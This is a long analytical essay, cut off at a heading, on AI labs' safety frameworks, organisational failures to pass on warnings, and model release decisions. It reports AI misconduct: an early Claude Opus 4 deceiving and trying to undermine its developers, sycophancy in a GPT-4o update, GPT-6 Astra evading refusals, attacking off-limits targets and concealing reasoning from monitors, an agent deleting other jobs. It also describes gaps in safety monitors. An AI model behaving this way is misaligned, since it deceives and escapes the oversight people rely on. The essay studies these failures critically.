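OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms that such a release has happened and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

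OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is true of some misuse, and the duty to acknowledge a change gives outsiders a chance to object. But two of the conditions are easier to meet when the rival behaves worse. If the rival has almost no safeguards, slightly better ones are still "more protective", and if dangerous help is already easy to get, another source adds little to the overall risk. Several companies with such a clause could each lower their standards to just above the worst.

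The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the new version as clearer than the old one but not "much of a commitment", because the framework did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

### Anthropic's weaker commitment to pause

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind was always conditional. The policy made the promise only "implicitly", in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, and a footnote contained an exception. According to GovAI, this exception originally covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version widened it to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

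Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, dropped the general commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. The stronger ones that it thinks future models will need became recommendations for the whole industry. What remains of the promise to delay depends on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
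| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means, for now, able to fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In the table, Anthropic makes no promise to delay when rivals are close behind and careless, the situation that worries it most. The burden of proof also has a new role, since Anthropic must delay only on clear evidence about its rivals. According to the policy, the company will in many cases lack enough information and have to use its judgement.

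Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, as in the biology tests of Claude Opus 4, and slower laboratory studies had not settled the matter. Second, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and federal safety rules had made little progress. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible".

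GovAI adds that the old rule gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. This is a serious defect, because people may avoid giving a warning that would automatically stop their own work.

Critics replied that a promise is worth little if it lapses when it becomes hard to keep. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's promises deserve trust. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, which Mowshowitz considers oversimplified but not wrong. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it broke no rule of its own. But many people had understood the promise to pause as binding, and GovAI faults the company for not correcting them.

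GovAI's two analysts disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it is going ahead. If that explanation relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and an independent trust must approve it. They worried mainly that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules, and that Anthropic would still be grading its own work. They added that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

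The timing also counts against Anthropic's case. Anthropic feared having to pause while less careful rivals moved ahead, but it acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". In its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, the company judged the risks from its models to be low and found that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". So it loosened the rule before it faced the situation it feared. That was a better time for careful thought than the eve of a release, but no actual case had shown the old rule to be unworkable. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by May 26, 2026.

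### OpenAI's rewrite of 2026

OpenAI's 2025 framework had a more demanding rule for models that reached "Critical", the top level of its scale. The company would have to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have Critical hacking ability. Eleven days later it announced that the framework would change, and on September 1 it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. By then the company had paused part of its work, but other Astra training and testing continued under stricter security.

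OpenAI said it made the change because the growing dangers of internal development called for a broader approach than the framework provided. It told reporters that the change was part of a general tightening and not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios. The practical changes support that account. OpenAI extended its monitoring to many more training runs, and estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. A company that only wanted an excuse to continue would be unlikely to accept that much extra computing.

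Outside reactions were warmer than those to Anthropic's change, but they were more about the pause than the rewriting. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that companies should take whatever time they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom thought it was a legitimate effort, but that its length and rigour would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment from inside the company (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

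The rule's weakness is that OpenAI can resume development after a halt once it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides what is adequate. It had no standard in place when the evidence about Astra arrived, so it had to write one for a model it had already built and intended to release, while its competitors kept working. If it had settled the standard in 2025, outsiders could have compared Astra's safeguards with a standard that wasn't written with Astra in mind.

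## How warnings weaken on the way to the decider

In a real ministry, the technician's report might pass through several people before reaching the director. Suppose the technician writes "eggs on 12 bean plants, do not release until we know why". Her supervisor has often seen caged insects lay in odd places, so he tells the head of the laboratory that there was "some egg-laying on beans under cage conditions". The head puts "minor host question, under review" in the weekly summary, and the official who briefs the director leaves it out because it is described as minor. Nobody has lied, but the director has much weaker evidence than the technician had.

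If three people in a chain each pass on 80% of the serious concerns they hear, only about half of those concerns will reach the director. Hearing no concerns should therefore give her little reassurance, unless she has reason to think that bad news usually reaches her.

### Structural secrecy and concealment

Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for cases where important information gets lost through division of labour and reporting lines, without anyone hiding it. Specialists don't see each other's results, and senior managers see only summaries. Concealment, by contrast, means deliberately withholding information from people while knowing they need it.

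The remedy depends on why the supervisor left out the eggs. If the weekly form has no space for unexpected results, the ministry should change the form. If he feared the director would cancel the release, he would probably leave them off the new form too. The two kinds of reason can be hard to separate, since a manager may sincerely believe that a problem is settled and also be glad not to have to mention it.

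### What senior NASA officials did not know

Before the Challenger launch, the shuttle programme had four levels of management. Contractors such as Thiokol were at Level IV. Larry Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz, the Marshall managers on the teleconference about the O-rings, were at Level III. Arnold Aldrich managed the whole shuttle programme at Level II, and Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, was at Level I.

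Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that they had not known that Thiokol first recommended against launching below 53°F, or that its engineers still opposed the launch after their managers decided to support it.

Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, had suggested early that evening that Reinartz warn Aldrich of a possible delay, but Reinartz testified that he decided not to. Around midnight, he and Mulloy called Aldrich about ice on the launch pad and the booster recovery ships, but apparently did not mention the O-rings. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, learned the next morning that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed the launch. He didn't tell Moore or Aldrich either, because he had also seen Thiokol's signed recommendation to go ahead.

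Reinartz said he did not report the concern because everyone responsible had discussed it and agreed on an answer, so he saw no clear requirement to do so. Aldrich thought the rules plainly required managers to report critical problems to him and, through him, to Moore. The commission was troubled by what it saw as a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems instead of passing them on.

Structural secrecy explains only part of this, because Reinartz also made a choice. But he had told Lucas about Thiokol's concern before the main call, and about 30 people took part in that call, so deliberate concealment seems unlikely. He seems to have treated the dispute as settled once Thiokol changed its recommendation. The weakness in the system was that one manager could make that judgement alone, without anyone above him knowing there had been a dispute.

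Other information had been disappearing for much longer. Aldrich searched the flight reviews and found that one from 1984 gave figures for O-ring erosion. A review about a year later only referred back to those figures, and later ones stated only that erosion had happened again and was not a concern. Marshall's booster staff had stopped classifying erosion as an anomaly, so they did not log it in the system that would have brought each case to Aldrich's office. Moore, Aldrich and Thomas did not know that Marshall had imposed a launch constraint, or that Mulloy had waived it six times.

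NASA headquarters and Marshall reviewed the joints together in the summer of 1985 without going through Aldrich. Marshall also wanted new booster casings to test the joints, and it arranged the budget for them directly with headquarters. Aldrich said that if the request had come through his office, he would have realised that something was wrong.

The clearest example of structural secrecy comes from the morning of the launch, when an ice inspection team pointed an infrared thermometer at the boosters and measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand one. The team had no motive to hide the reading, but didn't report it because NASA had no launch rule about surface temperatures. They also had no reason to know that engineers in Utah had spent the previous evening arguing about the effect of cold on the booster joints.

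The warning about ice did reach Aldrich, but in a softened form. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that ice from the launch tower would damage the vehicle's heat shield. Rocco Petrone, a Rockwell executive in California, told colleagues at the Kennedy Space Center to make sure NASA understood that the company felt it was not safe to launch. One of them, Robert Glaysher, instead told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Under a rule of "stop unless shown safe", that statement would have been enough to stop the launch. Aldrich, whose own engineers thought the ice was a small danger, took it as a reservation and went ahead. Ice did not cause the accident, so his engineers may have been right.

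The commission considered it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Thomas said the same about the 53°F limit. But both judgments came after the disaster, and Lucas, who knew part of the story, was satisfied by Thiokol's signature. Moore might have been satisfied too, but if he had known, he could have asked why Thiokol had changed its mind in half an hour.

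### Why people keep bad news to themselves

In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the reluctance to pass on bad news the "MUM effect". In their experiment, a student learned of a telephone call for another participant who had not yet arrived. The caller wanted that participant to ring home about either very good or very bad news. When the participant came in, students with good news tended to pass on the whole message, while those with bad news were more likely to mention the call without saying what kind of news it was.

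The students had not caused the bad news and had nothing to lose by delivering it, so fear of punishment cannot explain their reluctance. They may have wanted to avoid discomfort or to avoid looking callous. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tried to separate these explanations in *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News* (1987), in which participants told someone how they had done on an intelligence test. Participants took about twice as long to report a failure as a success when the test-taker could see them. The difference disappeared when the test-taker could not, which suggests that participants were mainly concerned with how they came across.

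An employee with bad news for a superior may worry about the consequences of reporting it. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The most common reason, given by 30%, was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference.

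The 85% figure is less striking than it sounds, because people counted if they had stayed silent even once in their career. The sample was also small, and nobody checked whether the concerns were sound. People's reasons for staying silent are more informative. A guarantee against dismissal would do little for someone who expects the boss to acknowledge the concern and then ignore it.

*Organizational Silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) proposes an explanation for why whole organisations fall silent. Managers who dislike criticism, and who think that employees are self-interested and that agreement is a sign of health, tend to centralise decisions and neglect ways for staff to report problems. Employees then conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless, and each person's silence confirms this for the others. The paper did not test this theory, but the theory fits the end of the Challenger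 teleconference, when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed after the engineers had already argued for hours and lost.

### Groupthink and the Bay of Pigs

The psychologist Irving Janis thought a warning could also fail inside the group that makes the decision. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he used "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives realistically.

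Janis thought that cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. The group also had to have faults in its organisation, such as isolation from outside experts, a leader who pushes a favourite option, no orderly method for weighing choices, or members with very similar backgrounds. Stress made it more likely, especially if nobody could see a better option than the leader's. He listed eight symptoms:

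- an illusion that the group cannot fail
- unquestioned belief in its own morality
- shared excuses for ignoring warnings
- a view of opponents as stupid, weak or evil
- members who censor their own doubts
- an illusion that everyone agrees
- direct pressure on anyone who dissents
- "mindguards", who shield the leader from unwelcome information

His leading example was the Bay of Pigs. On April 17, 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed in Cuba to start a revolt against Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured nearly 1,200. President John F. Kennedy's advisers assumed that if the landing failed, the exiles could join guerrillas in the Escambray Mountains. This was plausible when the plan was to land at Trinidad, close to the mountains. The planners then moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, about 80 miles away across swamps, but the advisers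 kept the assumption.

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, opposed the Bay of Pigs invasion in memos to the president but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told him not to push the matter further because the president had made up his mind. In Janis's terms, Schlesinger was censoring himself and Robert Kennedy was acting as a mindguard.

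Laboratory tests have supported only parts of Janis's theory. In an experiment Matie Flowers published in 1977, small groups of students discussed a school's staffing problem. Some leaders were told to state their own solution early, and others to encourage discussion. Groups whose leaders encouraged discussion suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the members already knew each other made no difference. James Esser's review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998), found little consistent evidence that cohesion does harm, and few experiments that tested more than one or two of Janis's conditions. Esser thought the theory had been more useful for suggesting research than for predicting results.

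A laboratory group is a poor substitute for a cabinet that has worked together under stress, so these experiments could have missed an effect of cohesion. But Philip Tetlock and colleagues had reached a similar result in 1992 by coding accounts of ten historical decisions. They found that the symptoms of groupthink were associated with organisational faults but not with cohesion or stress.

Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998), using declassified records and recollections that Janis didn't have. He concluded that Kennedy's decision was mainly political. Kennedy had attacked Dwight Eisenhower's administration for being soft on Cuba, and cancelling an invasion it had started planning would have made him look weak. Kennedy also relied on experts who had given him poor information. On this account, better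 discussion among his advisers might not have changed the decision, because his main reasons were not the ones they were discussing.

Some of the warnings about the plan to invade Cuba had weakened by the time they reached Kennedy. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the original plan, they wrote that it had a "fair chance" of success. David Gray, the general who led the review, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that this meant about 30%. Kennedy's advisers could easily have read it as better than even. They could have made that mistake without any group pressure, and a number in the report would have prevented it.

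Groups consider fewer options when the leader declares a preference early, and this narrower finding is what remains of groupthink. It gives leaders a good reason to speak last, but no reason to break up teams whose members like each other.

### OpenAI's safety board, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to Kevin Roose for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance* (2024) in The New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that some results had come from an early version, and said the board had approved the tests afterwards.

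Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes how the company's directors learned of the test. An employee asked one of them about it in a corridor, as the director was leaving a six-hour board meeting in which no one had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one.

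The test in India was small, and there is no public evidence that it hurt anyone. The failure to tell the directors about it could also have been structural, since Microsoft ran the test and OpenAI's staff may each have assumed that somebody else would report it. That explanation fits the three features less well, because Altman had given the directors a specific assurance about them that was wrong. He may have been careless or misinformed, but the directors could not have discovered the error from what he told them.

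In a later case, according to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression.

Some of this material reached the directors in a 52-page memo by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who accused Altman of a pattern of lying. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. In 2024, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in October 2025. He confirmed writing the memo and said most of its screenshots came from Murati. He had not checked some of the claims with the people involved, and said he had since learned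 the importance of first-hand knowledge.

Unlike Moore and Aldrich, the directors did receive a warning. It bypassed the chief executive, but it was second-hand and came from people in conflict with him, so it was easy to dispute.

Safety testers had too little time with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the main safety tests into about a week to keep its launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the testers had nine days and no time to double-check their work, and that an analysis after the release suggested the model was more persuasive than OpenAI's rules allowed.

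OpenAI's August 2024 system card rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, which was within the limit for release. This final assessment supported the decision to release the model, but executives had made that decision three months before the card appeared. When testers have to report before they can check their work, their evidence of a real danger may look doubtful, which makes it easy to discount just before a launch.

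### The gap in Anthropic's filters

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons had been off for part of its traffic for about eleven months. Anthropic had put them first in its 2025 plan for protecting Claude Opus 4, which it released under stricter rules because it could not rule out the danger.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not block anything on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) cites the company's report that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker. Anthropic thought such an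 attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors testing the models' safeguards.

The cause was a software setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anyone who looked for alerts from these platforms would have found none, even if contractors had been designing a pathogen. There is no sign that anyone hid the problem. It was structural secrecy built into software, and it led to the kind of failure in which no warning is ever produced.

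After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations:

| Source of the flagged conversations | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Contractors deliberately testing the safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractors | 62 | All |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served a harmless or harmful purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short and it thinks serious help with a weapon would take repeated sessions over weeks.

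That is probably right, but the check was weakest among testers, where an attacker was most likely to be. Testers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so an attacker with a tester's job would have looked like any other tester. Finding nothing in 30 of the 378 conversations is consistent with a problem in as many as one in ten of all 378. It is also hard to tell from a transcript why somebody asked a question.

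The gap matters more for decisions Anthropic had already made. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models' help with known biological and chemical weapons as very low. The gap was still open then, and the assessors had not considered that misuse could happen on the contractor platforms. Anthropic now thinks the risk in February was low, one step above very low. Until April 2026, Anthropic had also relied on these filters, without allowing for the gap, when deciding to release models under its ASL-3 standard, starting with Claude Opus 4.

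A small gap in coverage can matter a lot if attackers can find it. Suppose filters stop 95% of the dangerous requests they check, but 1% of dangerous requests come through an unfiltered route. Then about 6% get through instead of 5%. But if attackers learn of the route and all use it, all their requests get through. An executive who hears that the filters stop 95% of attacks also needs to know what share of traffic they cover, and whether outsiders could choose to send requests through the rest.

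Anthropic itself drew the most important conclusion, that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed, and was struck by how long such mistakes last. He quotes the company's account of another mistake, in which filters meant to keep certain transcripts of AI deception out of its training data were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. Anthropic partly blamed poor communication between its teams.

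Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use can lose warnings. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor reads 25% of the potentially consequential actions taken through common coding tools but only 0.2% of some other traffic, so it would probably miss an event that appears in only one record of that traffic. A second stage then removes false alarms, and researchers read about 50 cases a week. Mowshowitz notes that this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the real ones. Researchers would have too many false alarms to review without some such filter, but the people who set it are in effect choosing which warnings reach a human.

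In one incident, an unmonitored AI agent deleted many jobs that weren't its own on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

A one-word rating can also hide disagreement from people who see only the rating. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the same report. It also published a review of that part of the draft by its model Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages and documents. According to The Next Web, Claude wrote that the change had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

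### Channels for dissenting staff

An employee whose concern stalls in the ordinary reporting line can try to go around it. Until 2024 this was risky at OpenAI, where departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after Vox reported them in May 2024. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking companies for anonymous ways to reach their boards, regulators and independent experts. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of AI's dangers are not illegal.

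California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, partly fills that gap. It protects employees who report a developer of frontier models when they have reasonable cause to believe that it is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law also covers reports that the developer has violated SB 53. Employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

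Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They have to send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform directors and officers every quarter. This addresses the kind of silence that left Moore and Aldrich uninformed, because a middle manager can no longer be the last person to hear of a concern. However, a quarterly update would be far too slow for a report made on the eve of a release.

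The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a problem may therefore have no protection under it, and most contractors have none.

There is little evidence yet of how much people use these channels. The attorney general's first annual summary of reports is not due until 2027. In the best-known earlier case, OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sent directors a memo in 2023 about the company's security, which he considered badly inadequate. He says he received a warning for it and that OpenAI mentioned the memo when it dismissed him in 2024. OpenAI says it did not dismiss him for raising concerns. Either way, colleagues who heard his account had a reason to keep quiet.

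Formal rules also do little if a company undermines them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper. But the reviewers thought Meta had weakened it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They also advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

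Some staff resign and speak publicly. One Anthropic researcher announced his resignation in September 2026 over what he saw as irresponsible development by the company and its competitors, according to WDBO (2026). A resignation attracts attention, but it also leaves one fewer dissenter inside the company when it makes its next decision.

Outsiders can supply a warning that no employee has given. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. Members of Congress have had less success asking for information. Texas congressman Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions about its models' break-ins, including how often in the past year a model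 used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container.

Probably nobody knew about the gap in Anthropic's filters, in which case whistleblower laws would not have exposed it any sooner. To find it, somebody would have had to send a forbidden request through the contractor platform and notice that the model answered.

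## Decisions to release an AI model on mixed evidence

When a warning does reach the executives of an AI company, they usually also have much evidence that the model is ready. Outsiders can see at least some of the evidence for and against release in six such decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made between April 2025 and November 2026.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model had become sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

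OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the evidence before the launch was mostly good. The model did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some experienced staff who had spent time talking to the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call it sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of these impressions, but launched it because users had reacted well. A week later, it described the launch as "the wrong call".

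OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the problem for some time. The A/B test couldn't substitute for one, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. A flattering model and a better model would both have scored well, so a good score gave OpenAI little evidence of which one it had built.

The way OpenAI trained the update also made the A/B test weaker evidence. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. The A/B test measured these same ratings, so OpenAI was testing the model partly on what it had trained the model to get. OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Staff had tested the changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial. The fault may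 have appeared only when OpenAI combined them.

The safety tests would not have stopped the launch either. The tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a commentary also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the testers. That judgment is easier to make now than it was in April, because a vague feeling is weak evidence and testers may have had similar feelings about updates that turned out well.

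But few people would have minded waiting another week for this update, so even weak evidence justified a short delay. During the delay, OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt wrong and written a test for it. OpenAI describes its choice as launching the update or withholding it, which leaves out a short delay.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality faults as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

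### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The following month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, although Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, had advised against releasing an early version to the public or even to Anthropic's own staff. Apollo had found that this version deceived people strategically more than any other leading model it had studied. The model's 2025 system card reported Apollo's advice, along with its view that the model's attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed in practice.

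Anthropic changed the model's training before release. The early version had been far too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up. Anthropic thought this explained at least part of what Apollo saw, because many of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal at all costs. It reported that the final version was much less likely to obey harmful instructions, and released it under the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had adopted because of concerns about biological weapons.

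Anthropic's explanation was plausible, and Apollo could have tested it. If excessive obedience caused the deception, the final version should have deceived much less in the same scenarios. A second round of Apollo's tests would have been the most convincing way to show this, but Anthropic relied mainly on its own checks to justify the final version.

It is hard to know how much difference Apollo's advice made. Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo warned about, but companies normally train an early version further anyway.

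### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic next decided not to release a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, though it published a 244-page system card for it on April 7, 2026. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a publication on the governance of AI adoption, the company concluded that the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible. It instead gave access to selected technology partners under a scheme called Project Glasswing, aiming to give defenders a head start before less careful groups had equally capable models.

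The benefit of this head start depended on how long other developers took to catch up, which was about a month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a set of expert-level hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of them on average, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance, but GPT-5.5 clearly performed at a similar level. It also completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack on a company in two of ten attempts.

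OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. By December, AISI had found two later OpenAI models far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding ways into a network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. OpenAI sold both to ordinary customers, with safeguards.

Anthropic may still have been right to hold Mythos Preview back. A hospital that repaired a security flaw in April was safer in May, regardless of which company had the better model by then. AISI's scores also measure what a model can do, and a public version with working safeguards will do less than that for a criminal. But rivals' rapid progress limited how much risk Anthropic could remove by acting alone, and nobody can observe the attacks that an open release in April would have made possible.

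### OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar problem that summer with GPT-6 Astra and made a different choice. Its framework rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated Astra Critical after tests in which, among other things, the model found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

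An outside evaluator also found a large improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the "hard" challenges in one set, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release until it judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released the model to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the rollout to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, but Anthropic had not promised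 public access to Mythos within days.

OpenAI's own tests favoured release. Most of these results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking | 59% | 91.5% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
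| Attacked a planted, off-limits target when its assigned hacking task was too hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The first row shows a real improvement, since the share of dangerous requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement, because OpenAI notes in the system card that attack programs had written the fixed set of trick requests to defeat earlier models, which naturally did badly on them. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. In practice an attacker would repeat similar tricks, face further filters and risk losing the account. The true figure should therefore be much lower, but the refusal rate alone could not make the release safe.

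The last row also needs care, because some of the fall in flags could mean that misbehaviour had become harder to see. OpenAI decided whether Astra had misbehaved in the simulated coding tasks by judging its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. That difference probably does not explain the whole fall. For the two models to have misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have to catch serious misbehaviour less than half as often in Astra as in Sol.

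Astra's rate is about one flag in every 1,600 tasks. If OpenAI's staff gave the new model more than about twice as many tasks as the old one, they would see more serious flags in total, even though each task was safer.

### The UK institute's contrary findings

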